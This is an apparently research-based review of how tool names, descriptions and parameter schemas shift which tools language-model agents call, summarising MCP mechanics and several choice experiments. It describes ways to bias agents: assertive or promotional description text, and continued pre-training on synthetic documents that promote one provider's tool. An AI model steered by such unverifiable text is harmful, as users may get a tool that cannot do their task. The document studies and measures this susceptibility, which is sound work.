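# How Tool Names, Descriptions and Schemas Affect Which Tools Language-Model Agents Call

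## What an agent is shown about a tool and how it picks one

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model acts by calling tools, which are functions outside the model that, for example, send an email, query a database or fetch a web page. The model picks a tool by reading its tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and a parameter schema that lists the tool's inputs. People other than the agent's operators often write this definition, and they can change it at any time. The question is how much changing the definition, while the tool and the model stay the same, affects which tool the model calls and what inputs it provides.

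Much of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. In the protocol's architecture overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the host is the application that runs the model, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or remotely. The host connects to each server through a separate client, a component that only manages that connection. A developer can also skip MCP and pass tool definitions directly to the model's API, and the steps below stay nearly the same.

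### One request, step by step

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five models a set of similar user requests. One was to send an email to kevin@example.com with the subject "Delivery Update", saying that a delivery should arrive on Thursday.

Before the model can do anything with the request, the host has to find out what tools there are. It sends each server a `tools/list` message, and the server returns its definitions. One of them might look like this (Li and colleagues used nearly the same one; the description inside `to` is an addition):

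```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send a new email.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Recipient email address"
      },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  }
}
```

The `name` is the identifier that the model must write to call the tool. The first `description` covers the tool as a whole. Everything under `inputSchema` is the parameter schema, written in a standard notation called JSON Schema. In it, `properties` gives each parameter a name and a type, and `required` lists the parameters a call must include. The second `description`, inside `to`, is a field description, which explains a single parameter. The `subject` and `body` parameters have none, so the model has to work out what goes in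 them from their names alone.

Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) also allows a definition to include a display title, icons, a schema for the tool's output and annotations about its behaviour. The host determines which of these, if any, the model receives. The sample code in Model Context Protocol's *Build an MCP client* copies only the name, description and input schema into the request to the model. With a host built that way, a user could see a display title that the model never receives.

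Next, the host merges the lists from all its servers into one. Two servers may both offer a tool called `send_email`, so the specification suggests putting a server identifier in front of the tool name. Li and colleagues imitate this in their experiments by joining the server name and tool name into a single name field. The model can therefore see the server's name as well as the tool's.

If there are many tools, the host may hold most of them back. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide suggests having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn (it calls this "just a soft suggestion") and describes a tool search that loads further definitions only when they are needed. MCP hosts can do something similar. A tool's definition then also affects whether the search finds it. If the search misses a tool, the model can't pick it, however well its definition would have compared with the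 others. The remaining tools, in the order the model sees them, make up the candidate list.

The definitions then go into the model's context, the text it processes before it writes anything. On OpenAI's models, they become part of the system message, the instructions that come before the conversation, and OpenAI bills them as input. The model gets the instructions, the tool definitions and the request about Kevin's delivery as one long document.

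The model then either answers in prose or writes a call. A call consists of a tool name and a set of arguments, here `send_email` with Kevin's address in `to`, the subject line in `subject` and a sentence about Thursday in `body`. Under the default setting, the model may call no tool, one tool or several. As a rule of thumb, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude makes a call when the request maps to "that tool's described capability" and the answer is not already in the context. A developer can use the system prompt to make Claude more or less likely to call a tool.

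When the model writes a call to send an email, the host works out which server the tool belongs to and passes the call to it in a `tools/call` message. The server runs the code that sends the email and returns a result, which the host adds to the conversation. The model reads the result and either makes another call or writes its reply to the user. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a loop that continues for as long as the model's response ends in a tool call.

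If an argument in a tool call fails the server's checks, such as a date in the wrong format, the server returns an error that the model can read and act on. A call to a tool name that does not exist produces a different kind of error, which models are less likely to recover from, according to the MCP specification. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

### Why the wording can matter at all

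The model receives a tool's definition before the call and its result afterwards, but never sees the tool's code. Anthropic tells developers that "Claude never receives your implementation". OpenAI recommends that developers check whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information they gave the model, which it calls the intern test.

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change while the model is in use. Its output depends on those weights, the text in its context and some randomness in how it samples words. A tool definition is part of the context, so rewriting a sentence of a description can lead the model to make a different call even when the weights, the tool's code and the user's request stay the same. Many edits may have no effect, and it takes experiments to find out which ones affect the model's calls.

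If a provider rewrites the code behind `send_email` but leaves the definition alone, the model's first choice cannot reflect the change, because nothing in its context has changed. Only the result returned by the tool could reveal the change.

Training affects how a model reads a tool definition. Anthropic publishes schemas for a few common tools, such as a shell and a text editor, and reports that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because its training included thousands of successful runs with those exact signatures. Presumably a weaker effect holds for ordinary tools, so that a parameter with a familiar name like `to` is easier for a model to interpret than one called `params_dict`, which gives it little information. This is one reason to expect the same edit to affect different models differently.

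There is also no standard text for a given job against which to compare an edit. Li and colleagues examined metadata for 367,174 MCP tools from five public registries. Among the email tools, 169 records named `send_email` used 78 different sets of parameters. The most common set (`to`, `subject`, `body`, `cc`, `bcc`) accounted for only 14.8% of the records. Most of the descriptions were brief. A provider therefore has a lot of room to change how an email tool is presented without changing what it does.

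### Picking the tool and filling in the call

Editing a tool's name, description or schema can affect two separate outcomes, tool selection (which listed tool the model calls, if any) and argument filling (what values it passes to the tool). Suppose a provider renames the parameter `to` as `recipient_id`, but the code still expects an email address. A model that sees this tool next to a rival might now pass it over, because the new name suggests an account number that the user never supplied. Or the model might still select the tool but fill in the argument differently, by entering "Kevin" instead of the address or by looking for an ID.

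A tool's whole definition, including its parameter schema, is in the context before the model starts writing. The model can therefore use the schema, as well as the name and description, when choosing a tool, and Li and colleagues find that models do.

Developers can use API settings to control the choice of tool and the format of its arguments separately. OpenAI's API lets them force a call to a named function, so the model only has to fill in the arguments. The same API has a strict mode that makes the arguments conform to the schema. Strict mode guarantees that `to` will contain a string, but not that the string is Kevin's address, so a valid call can still email the wrong person.

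### Which edits leave the tool as it was

The studies test several kinds of edit, and it matters a good deal whether an edit changes only the text or also what the agent can do.

| Edit | Example | Does the function stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a description | "Send a new email." gains a line on what the tool returns | Yes |
| Renaming a tool | `send_email` becomes `send_gmail` | Yes, but calls under the old name fail |
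| Renaming a parameter | `to` becomes `recipient_id` | Yes, if the code treats the new field as it did the old |
| Regrouping parameters | `to`, `subject` and `body` move inside one object | Yes, if no input appears or disappears |
| Reordering the list | `send_email` moves from first place to third | Yes |
| Adding or removing a tool | A second email tool joins the list | For the tools that stay, yes; the agent as a whole may gain or lose abilities |

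Researchers have to check that the "if" condition in the middle rows holds. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, do this with software. They rewrite the schemas of a working set of tools, and the software translates each call in the new form back into the original action. They count a rewrite as equivalent only if the translated calls carry out the same actions as before. In their terms, a tool schema is one of many representations of the action space, the set of things that the agent can do.

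Their rewrites go well beyond those in the table. Some merge several tools into one, with an argument that selects which of the old functions to run, or split one tool into several by the value of an argument. Others remove all descriptions or reorder the parameters. Others spread one action over several calls, so the agent has to open a transaction, write the arguments one at a time and then commit. In these last variants the agent can still reach the same final states, so the function is unchanged in a strict sense, but the agent has to make more calls and can go wrong at each one. These changes are more than a rewording, and it is debatable whether they still count as edits to the text.

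Other edits do change the function. If a provider adds an optional `cc` field, the tool can serve requests that it couldn't before. A new required field might require information that the user never gave. When selection shifts after an edit like this, the model may be correctly choosing the only tool that fits the request. Li and colleagues keep this effect out of their main comparisons by using candidates that can all serve the request.

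A provider only partly controls the order of the tool list. Under the MCP specification, servers should return their tools in the same order every time, mainly so that hosts can cache the list. The host then combines lists from several servers, so when one company adds a tool, it introduces a competitor to other companies' tools and may also move them down the list.

### Three scales for the size of an effect

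Studies report effects as shares, ratios or log-odds, and the same result can look much larger on one scale than on another. A selection share is the fraction of trials in which the model chooses a given tool. A ratio divides the number of times the model chose one tool by the number of times it chose another. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is the chance of choosing a tool divided by the chance of not choosing it. When the model must choose between only two tools, the ratio equals the odds.

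If an agent picks one of two tools in every trial and chooses the edited tool ten times as often as the original, the edited tool's share is 10/11, or about 91%, which is 41 percentage points above an even split. The log-odds of choosing the edited tool are ln 10, or about 2.3.

Log-odds turn up because of the statistical model that some researchers fit to the choices. Li and colleagues use a conditional logit, in which the probability of choosing the tool at place *i* in the list is

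P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here *x* is 1 for a tool with one version of the text and 0 for a tool with the other. The coefficient β measures how much the version with *x* = 1 helps a tool get chosen, and γ measures how much being listed at a given position helps, compared with being listed last. The sum runs over all the candidates. Fitting β and γ together is meant to separate the effect of wording from the effect of position. Averages can hide the effect of position. If a model always picks the first of two tools, and researchers list each tool first half of the time, each gets a 50% share, the same as if the model chose at random.

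A log-odds coefficient can also be used for lists of different lengths, unlike a share. If β is still 2.3 and position has no effect, an edited tool listed with two unedited rivals gets a share of 10/12, or 83%. That is lower than the 91% it gets against one rival, but it is now 50 points above an even split, which is 33% for three tools.

Near the top of the range, the ratio and the log-odds rise steeply while the share barely changes. Going from 91% to 99% adds 8 percentage points to the share, but it raises the ratio from 10 to 99 and doubles the log-odds to 4.6. At 100% neither the ratio nor the log-odds is finite, and Li and colleagues mark such cases instead of printing a number.

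A ratio such as "ten times as often" may compare an edited tool with its rival or with itself before the edit. If the two tools start out equally likely to be called, the second kind of ratio can't exceed 2, because the edited tool's share can rise only from 50% to 100%. It also helps to check how a study counts trials in which the model called no tool. Li and colleagues exclude these trials and failed requests, which together make up at most 1.3% of the trials for any model and task.

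### A changed preference is not a lost email

Suppose both tools in the list can send the email telling Kevin about his delivery. If rewording one of them raises its share of calls from 50% to 91%, the model's preference has changed, but Kevin still gets his email and the agent is no worse at its task. The change still matters to the providers competing for calls, and to users if one service is slower or less reliable. If the second tool only saves drafts, however, an edit that makes the model choose it more often reduces the agent's accuracy, because Kevin doesn't get the email when the model picks that tool.

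Most tests of tool use list only one right tool for the task. Liu and colleagues score whole tasks, and count a task as a success only when the agent's actions exactly match the correct ones. A drop in that score might come from a wrong tool, a wrong argument or a missing step.

An edit can have effects of very different size in the two sorts of test, even if it changes the tool's odds of being chosen by the same factor in both. Suppose an edit multiplies those odds by ten. If the tool is one of two interchangeable tools that start level, its share rises by 41 points, from 50% to about 91%. If the tool is instead a distractor, a similar-looking wrong answer, and the model prefers the right tool by 99 to 1, the edit reduces that lead to 9.9 to 1. Accuracy then drops from 99% to about 91%, a loss of 8 points. If the right tool had led by 999 to 1, the loss would be under one point. This arithmetic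 assumes that the edit adds the same amount to the log-odds in every setting, which may well be false.

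## Choice experiments on reworded descriptions

Researchers can test whether wording alone affects tool selection by giving a model two tools that do the same job, changing the description of one and counting the calls to each. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that the tool with the edited description could get over ten times as much use as the one with the original. Haochuan Wang (2026) ran a more tightly controlled version in *Advertising to Agents* and included pairs in which the better-advertised tool couldn't do what the user asked.

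### A tool against its own copy

Faghih and colleagues started from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of whether models write correct function calls. They used its simplest test cases, which each have one user query and one tool that can answer it. To each case they added a second tool with an identical interface but an edited description. They tested each case with the two tools listed in both orders to balance out any effect of position.

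In the email example, the model would see two tools that both take `to`, `subject` and `body`. One would have the description "Send a new email." The other's description would add a line saying that the tool is actively maintained. If that line had no effect, the model would call the two tools equally often across the two orders in which they are listed.

The researchers tried eight kinds of edit. Four of them promote the tool:

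- an assertive cue, which is a confident line urging the model to use the tool
- a claim that the tool is actively maintained
- name-dropping, which links the tool to a company such as OpenAI or Google
- a numerical claim

The other four are closer to ordinary rewriting. They add a usage example, change the length, switch between a professional and a casual tone, or put the description in several languages.

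The experiments tested all of these edits on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The assertive cue had the largest effect of any single edit, and GPT-4.1 used tools with such a cue up to seven times as often as the originals. Claims of active maintenance also raised usage strongly, and mentioning a brand name reliably drew more calls to a tool. Combining several edits to make a description more confident, credible and wordy had the strongest effect overall. The figure of over ten times applies to both models.

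### What counts as using a tool

Faghih and colleagues measure each tool's correct usage rate, the fraction of test cases in which the model calls that tool at least once with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones. Because the model can call both tools correctly in the same test case, or neither, the two rates can add up to more or less than 100%, and their ratio is not the odds of choosing one tool over the other.

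Suppose that in 100 test cases a model calls only the edited tool in 72, calls both tools in 8 and makes no correct call in the other 20. The model never chooses the original tool alone, but the correct usage rates are 80% for the edited tool and 8% for the original, a ratio of ten to one. A model that often calls both tools will have a ratio closer to 1, even if it always chooses the edited tool when it calls only one.

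A usage rate cannot exceed 100%, so if the edited tool is used more than ten times as often as the original, the original's rate must be below 10%.

The measure also mixes tool selection with argument filling. This hardly matters for most of the edits, because both tools take the same inputs and saying that a tool is actively maintained shouldn't make an email address easier to fill in. But a usage example could raise the rate either by leading the model to pick the tool or by helping it write a correct call to a tool it would have picked anyway.

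### The same edits on 17 models

Faghih and colleagues then tested the most effective edit from each category and the combined edit against each other on 17 models. These included open and closed models of various sizes, some trained mainly on examples and others with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Some were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

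In the results pooled over all 17 models, assertive cues and combined edits again did best. Larger models and reasoning models were still susceptible, much like ordinary ones. Claims of active maintenance worked especially well on proprietary models, while brand names and numerical claims had subtler effects. The ranking of edits is therefore fairly consistent across models, but pooled results can't show whether every model responds to a similar degree. The paper came out in November 2025, so it doesn't cover later models.

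The matches between edited tools resemble a real market more closely, since several providers may be promoting their tools at once. If every email tool's description had the same assertive sentence, none would gain an advantage from it. An edit that attracts many calls against an unedited rival may attract few against one with a similar edit.

The paper's title calls the models' choices unreliable, and these results give some reason to agree. A careful chooser would give little weight to the words "actively maintained", because any provider can write them whether or not they are true. Leaning towards that tool is still arguably sensible, since the two tools are otherwise identical and a maintained tool is a better bet than an abandoned one. An assertive cue gives even less reason to prefer a tool, yet it had the largest effect of any single edit. The researchers' explanation is that nothing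 ties a description to how the tool behaves, and they suggest basing selection partly on records of past use.

### Praise with the facts taken out

Adding an assertive sentence to a description also makes it longer, and words such as "fastest" suggest something about the tool's abilities. The model might be responding to the length or to the suggested ability. Wang tried to rule out both explanations.

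He built each description from up to four parts. Both tools in a pair had the same plain statement of what they do. He could add a phrase of praise, a specification that someone could check (such as "Forecast grid resolution 9 km"), and neutral filler to even out the length. A script confirmed that no praise phrase contained numbers, units or words about capability. The model was given one request and two listings and had to call exactly one tool, so the results are ordinary selection shares with no "both" or "neither" responses. He ran every trial with the listings in both orders.

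Wang preregistered this study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any data. He tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. He ran nano on 11 domains, such as weather forecasts and email, with 20 variants of the listings in each, but ran mini on only three of them for budget reasons. He kept a further three domains sealed until the analysis was final, to check whether the results would carry over.

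The effects below are changes in the share of trials in which the model picked the praised tool, compared with the same tool without praise.

| Kind of praise | Example | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 points | +39 points |
| Social proof | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
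| Outcome framing | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four stacked | | +44 | +43 |

The stacked praise in Wang's study stated no facts about the tool, yet it added 43 points. Two equivalent tools start near an even split, so no edit can add more than about 50. This limit is also why the separate effects add up to more than the stacked one. From an even start, a gain of 43 points gives the praised tool 93% of the calls, or about 13 for every one that goes to its rival. Faghih and colleagues counted usage differently, but the tenfold gap they found is of the same order.

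The effect of stacked praise held up on the sealed domains, but no single kind of praise had a significant effect there after Wang corrected for multiple tests. On the original domains, the effects of authority and outcome framing on nano were also not significant after correction. With only three sealed domains, a real but moderate effect could miss the significance threshold. The large effect of stacked praise is much better supported than the ranking of the four kinds. Wang calls the preregistered results provisional until people have finished rating the phrases without knowing which category each belongs to.

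### A specification against a superlative

In Wang's experiment, a checkable specification had no clear advantage over a single superlative such as "world-class". For nano, the specification did 3.2 points worse, with a 95% interval from 9.1 points worse to 2.7 better. For mini, it did 0.4 points better, with an interval extending more than 10 points in either direction. Wang chose the mini comparison after seeing the data. The nano interval makes a large advantage for specifications unlikely, but the mini interval is too wide to tell.

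Wang concludes that the models gave checkable claims no more weight than praise. This describes their choices correctly, but it is less clear that the models made a mistake. A user who wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow may not need a 9 km forecast grid. The model also can't verify that figure while it is choosing a tool, so it has only the provider's word for it, as it does for the praise.

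An earlier experiment of Wang's also found no benefit from more concrete claims. He added made-up statistics and endorsements to descriptions that already had vague praise. Pooled over the models, the share of picks fell by 2 points. GPT-5.4-mini picked the fuller description in 84% of trials, against 96% for the one with vague praise alone. Faghih and colleagues found that brand names and numbers help a tool, but they compared such claims with a plain description, whereas Wang added his to text that had already won most of the picks and so had little to gain. Wang's experiment was exploratory, with no preregistered hypothesis.

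### Claude and other models

The preregistered study covers only two small OpenAI models. For other models, Wang relies on the same set of exploratory experiments, in which a sales-heavy description competed with a neutral one of the same tool. These experiments had looser controls, since the sales text was longer and contained words that hinted at capability, and Wang had picked the domains because earlier runs showed large effects in them. He therefore uses the results only for the direction of the effect and how it varies between models.

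All five models in the main comparison picked the sales-heavy tool more than half the time. DeepSeek-V3 picked it in 95% of trials, o4-mini in 92%, GPT-5.4-mini in 82%, GPT-5.4-nano in 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68%. A sixth model, GPT-4o, was tested in only one experiment, which used four levels of sales text. Its preference for the sales-heavy tool ranged from zero to 27 percentage points above an even split.

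Claude stood out more when Wang tested the kinds of praise one at a time. A superlative alone raised the share to between 93% and 100% for DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini. For Claude the share was 48%, and none of the other kinds moved it more than 3 points from an even split. Claude still favoured the full sales text, perhaps because several kinds of praise affect it only in combination. Or it may have been responding to the extra length and the hints about capability, and hardly at all to the praise. Wang's data can't distinguish these explanations, because he removed the hints and evened out the length only in the preregistered study, which did not include Claude.

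Outcome framing was the second most effective kind of praise in the exploratory experiments, at 23 points above an even split, but the least effective in the preregistered study. Wang suggests this is because the earlier phrases included words like "fastest", which his script later ruled out.

The models also differed when the list had five tools. DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the tool with the sales-heavy description in every trial, while Claude picked it in 47%, against the 20% expected by chance. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim that large and reasoning models are as susceptible as others. Susceptibility seems common, but Claude was considerably less susceptible, at least in these experiments.

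### When the praised tool can't do the job

In the pairs described so far, either tool could handle the request. Wang also built pairs in which only one tool could, and praised the other one. In some of these pairs, the praised tool covered the wrong region or language. In others, its numerical limit was too low, such as a tool that could email only 3 people when the user wanted to email 120.

The preregistered analysis pools both kinds of pair. Over all 11 domains, stacked praise made nano pick the incapable tool 13 points more often. On these domains, mini's results met the criterion Wang had set in advance for supporting his hypothesis, but nano's did not. On its own, this would be a modest and somewhat uncertain effect.

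Wang then split the pairs by type of limit, so the rest of this comparison is post hoc. In the seven domains with a coverage limit, neither model ever picked the incapable tool, with or without praise. For nano, this included 280 trials with stacked praise (seven domains, 20 variants, two orders). In the four domains with a numerical limit, nano picked the incapable tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. The pooled increase of 13 points is thus an average of 35 points in these four domains and zero in the other seven.

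The size of the effect also varied a lot between numerical domains. The last two rows of the table come from the sealed domains, and a dash means Wang did not test mini on that pair.

| Application | The request needs | Praised tool's limit | Other tool's limit | Nano picks the incapable tool, without → with praise | Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File management | a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% → 80% | – |
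| Web search | 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% → 68% | 0% → 43% |
| Calendar booking | 40 attendees | 5 | 100 | 5% → 35% | 0% → 0% |
| Email | 120 recipients | 3 | 500 | 0% → 20% | – |
| Code execution | a 5-minute run | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Data analysis | 250,000 rows | 1,000 | 10 million | 3% → 13% | 0% → 0% |

Some of nano's worst results came where the request and the tool's limit used different units, and nano had to compare 300 MB with 2 GB, or 5 minutes with 10 seconds. In web search the units matched, but the tool fell only ten results short of the request. The mismatch is easier to spot when the request is to email 120 people and the tool allows 3, and nano failed less often there. Calendar booking fits this pattern less well, and as Wang says, six applications are too few to establish the cause. Mini failed only in web search.

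The earlier arithmetic about distractors assumed that an edit multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen by the same factor whether or not the tool is right for the job, and these figures allow a rough check. Between equivalent tools, stacked praise multiplied nano's odds of picking the praised one by about 15. In the numerical conflicts, where the praised tool could not do the job, the factor was about 4 for file management, 5 for data analysis, 10 for calendar booking, 11 for code execution and 25 for web search. It is undefined for email because nano never picked the incapable tool without praise. These factors clearly aren't constant, and they are loose estimates because each share rests on only about 40 trials. But they lie on both sides of 15, so praise seems to have had a roughly similar effect whether or not the praised tool could do the job.

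The harm from praise therefore depended largely on how strongly nano preferred the right tool without it. In data analysis, nano chose the right tool in 97% of trials without praise, and praise lowered that by only 10 points. In file management, its choices were close to chance even without praise. In the coverage pairs, its preference for the right tool may have been so strong that even a factor of 15 produced no visible errors. Alternatively, nano may never choose a tool with the wrong region, however much the description praises it. The absence of errors in 280 trials is consistent with both explanations.

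Praise hardly ever led the models to pick a tool that asked for access to data the task didn't need; the effect was at most 3 points. But the requests in those pairs said outright that the task needed no personal data, whereas the requests in the capability pairs only described the task and left the model to work out which limit mattered. This may explain why the results differed, and praise might have a larger effect when a user doesn't mention personal data.

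The exploratory experiments gave a similar split for some larger models. DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini never picked a promoted tool with the wrong coverage, but they picked one with a lower numerical limit in 75% to 100% of trials. The limit mattered less here, though, because the user only wanted broad coverage, so picking a tool that returned 5 search results instead of 10 was a poor choice but not a failure. Claude picked the tool with the lower limit in only 28% of trials, but it was the only model to pick the one with the wrong coverage, in 18% of trials. Praise may not fully explain those picks, since Claude responded little to single phrases of praise.

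### How far this carries over to ordinary edits

In most of these trials, both tools could do the job and their listings differed in little but wording. Even a slight preference can decide such a choice, so the trials are a sensitive test of wording, but their ratios are a poor guide to what happens when the listed tools do different things. An agent asked to email Kevin won't book a meeting instead just because the calendar tool is described as "world-class". Wang's coverage pairs, where praise changed nothing, are closer to that situation.

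Many of the edits are also advertising. Wang notes that other researchers have gone further and deliberately optimised descriptions to attract calls. A provider maintaining a tool usually edits its description for other reasons, such as to correct an error or document a limit. Among the edits that Faghih and colleagues tried, the usage example and the changes in length and tone look most like maintenance, and none of them is among the strongest single edits.

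Yet a purely factual edit can also shift calls. The specification in Wang's study is the kind of line a conscientious maintainer might add. On nano, a superlative gained 31 points and the specification did 3 points worse, which implies a gain of about 28. The same subtraction gives about 39 points on mini, though that figure rests on only three domains. A provider who adds one true sentence about forecast resolution, without meaning to compete for traffic, could take a large share of calls from an equally good weather tool whose provider has changed nothing.

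## Choice experiments that separate names, descriptions and parameters

Faghih and colleagues edited only descriptions, as did Wang. A provider can also rename a tool or change its parameters, and two groups have compared these kinds of edit. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that edits to descriptions shifted choices most and edits to parameters least. Li and colleagues found that edits to the parameter schema had the largest effects and edits to tool names had hardly any. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups edited the text in very different ways and changed different parts of the parameters.

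### Five real services for each job

Blankenstein and colleagues took real tool definitions from RapidAPI, a marketplace where companies sell access to online services, and used text similarity to find tools that do the same job, such as weather forecasting, translation or geocoding (converting between addresses and coordinates). GPT-4 flagged tools that didn't belong, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. They ended up with 10 groups of five interchangeable tools. For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that all five tools could answer, and the researchers removed any that favoured one provider.

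In each run, the model saw the five definitions, wrote a short chain of reasoning and called at most one tool. It got each request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once, for a total of 500 runs per group. If nothing in the definitions affected the choice, each tool would get about 20% of the calls.

The researchers measured how far the actual shares were from this even split with the total variation distance. For K tools with selection shares P₁ to P_K, it is

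δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Each term in the sum is the gap between one tool's share and an even share. A call that goes to the wrong tool widens two gaps, one above the even share and one below it, so halving the sum counts the call once.

Suppose a model gives five weather tools 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 0% of its calls. These shares differ from an even 20% by 40, 0, 10, 10 and 20 percentage points, which add up to 80. The distance is half of that, or 0.40, meaning 40% of the calls would have to move to other tools to make the shares even. An even split has a distance of 0, and the maximum with five tools is 0.8, when one tool gets every call.

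The average distance for the seven main models ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but distances varied widely between groups of tools. All the models concentrated on one geocoding tool, while their choices among language identification tools were more even.

The other five models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest Qwen3 model and ToolLLaMA-2-7B. All seven date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's *model deprecations* lists versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June and October 2024, with a tentative retirement date in October 2025. Microsoft's *model retirements* lists the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 mini as the replacement for GPT-3.5-turbo. DeepSeek's results varied unusually between runs, which the researchers attributed to an unannounced update during the study to the model behind the address they were calling. They then repeated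 the DeepSeek runs on a single version.

Five of the seven models tended to favour the same tools, with GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA as the exceptions. This suggests that the preferences come largely from something the models share, such as similar training data or a similar way of processing the definitions.

### What the favourites had in common

The researchers tested seven features of the 50 tools as predictors of their selection shares. The best predictor was how similar a tool's description was in meaning to the users' requests. Its correlation with selection share was 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, though with 50 tools the last figure could easily be chance. The number of parameters, the length of the text and the number of promotional words predicted little. Together, the seven features explained only 14% of the variation in shares for GPT-4.1 mini and 39%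 for ToolLLaMA.

A real effect of promotional words could easily go unnoticed in these data, because the 50 tools differed in many ways at once and a count of words like "efficient" is a crude measure of praise. The result is therefore compatible with Wang's finding that praise can add 43 points to a tool's share, which came from comparing tools that were otherwise identical.

### Scrambled and swapped text

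To find out which text caused the preferences, Blankenstein and colleagues edited the tool definitions and reran the tests, reporting results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5-turbo. Some edits replaced the names, the descriptions or the field descriptions of all five tools with random text. Others scrambled only the name or the description of the group's most popular tool, or swapped its description with that of the least popular one.

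For these tests they measured the total variation distance between the shares before and after an edit. A distance of 0.45 means that the edit moved 45% of the calls from some tools to others. Scrambling everything had the largest effect. The next largest effects on Gemini were:

- 0.45 for scrambling all the descriptions, including those of the fields
- 0.42 for scrambling only the description of the most popular tool
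- 0.34 for swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools

Scrambling the names had smaller and more variable effects, and scrambling only the field descriptions had the smallest. Editing descriptions also shifted GPT-3.5-turbo's choices more than editing names or field descriptions did, but its shifts were smaller on average (0.23, against 0.31 for Gemini). Each of the three Gemini figures above has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across the groups, so their order is uncertain.

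The same edit had different effects in different groups. In one group, swapping the two tools' descriptions reversed their popularity. In another, the unpopular tool gained only a little, and the shares of unedited tools also changed. In a third, the swap changed almost nothing. Scrambling the favourite's description reduced its share to nearly zero in one group, but in two others it spread the calls more evenly among the tools.

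Gemini's choices became more uneven when the descriptions were nonsense, with a distance of about 0.42 from an even split, even though it had less information to choose by. The researchers attribute this to "residual, non-obvious priors", meaning leanings with no clear basis in the text. But the scrambling left some of the parameter schema readable, including the parameter names, and Gemini may have relied more on those once the rest was unreadable.

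### Training a model on one provider's text

A model could also prefer a tool because its training data mentioned the tool. Blankenstein and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using a language identification tool from the provider API-Ninjas that the model rarely chose. They had Gemini write documents in the style of blog posts, how-to guides and release notes that repeatedly mentioned the tool and its description. They then continued the model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), on about 3.5 million tokens of this material.

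The tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and reached 12.8% by the end, still below the 20% of an even split. Since most of the gain came early, more text of the same kind would probably not have raised its share above that level.

The experiment covered one model and one tool. It compared the trained model only with its earlier versions, so further training on any text might have caused some of the rise. Still, the definitions and requests were the same throughout. A tool's share can apparently change without any edit to its definition if the agent's operator switches to a model trained on more text about the tool.

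### Changing one field at a time

Li and colleagues constructed tools that differed only in the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameter schema, rather than collecting tools that already differed. They gave each field two versions, based on forms they had seen in public registries. For names and schemas, one version was common and the other less common. For descriptions, one was brief and the other also explained the parameters and, for some tools, the result.

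They used five tasks, with these two versions of each schema:

| Task | Common schema | Less common schema |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | `to`, `subject`, `body` | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` |
| Get the weather | `location` | `input` |
| Create an issue (a bug report or task on GitHub) | `owner`, `repo`, `title`, `body` | a single `params_dict`, with no fields listed inside it |
| Place an order | `customer_id`, `item_id`, `quantity` | the same three fields inside `create_order_requests` |
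| Create a pull request (a proposed change to code) | `owner` and `repo`, plus three other fields | `repository`, plus the same three fields |

GPT-5.6 wrote 50 requests per task, and the researchers checked them by hand. They tested lists of two, three and five tools and rotated the order. With three tools, one or two had the common version of the field under test. This gives six possible arrangements, so each field got 300 trials per model and task.

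The tests ran in August and September 2026 on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. These models are much newer than those in BiasBusters; Sonnet 4.6, for example, was released on 17 February 2026, according to Google Cloud. The researchers turned off reasoning where they could and set it to the minimum for Gemini, so the results may not hold for agents that reason at length before each call.

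To analyse the choices, they fitted the conditional logit separately for each field. Suppose a list has three tools and only the last one has the common schema. The probability that the model picks it is then

P(last) = exp(β) / [exp(γ₁) + exp(γ₂) + exp(β)]

Each exponential is the weight of one tool. β is the advantage of the common schema, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the advantages of the first and second places. The names and descriptions cancel out because they are the same for all three tools.

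If β and both γs are zero, the last tool's chance is one in three. If β is 3.82 and position has no effect, the last tool's weight is about 46, against 1 for each of the others, and the model picks it 96% of the time. If the first position also has an advantage of γ₁ = 3, the first tool's weight rises to about 20 and the last tool's share falls to 68%, so a strong schema preference can still outweigh a strong preference for the first position.

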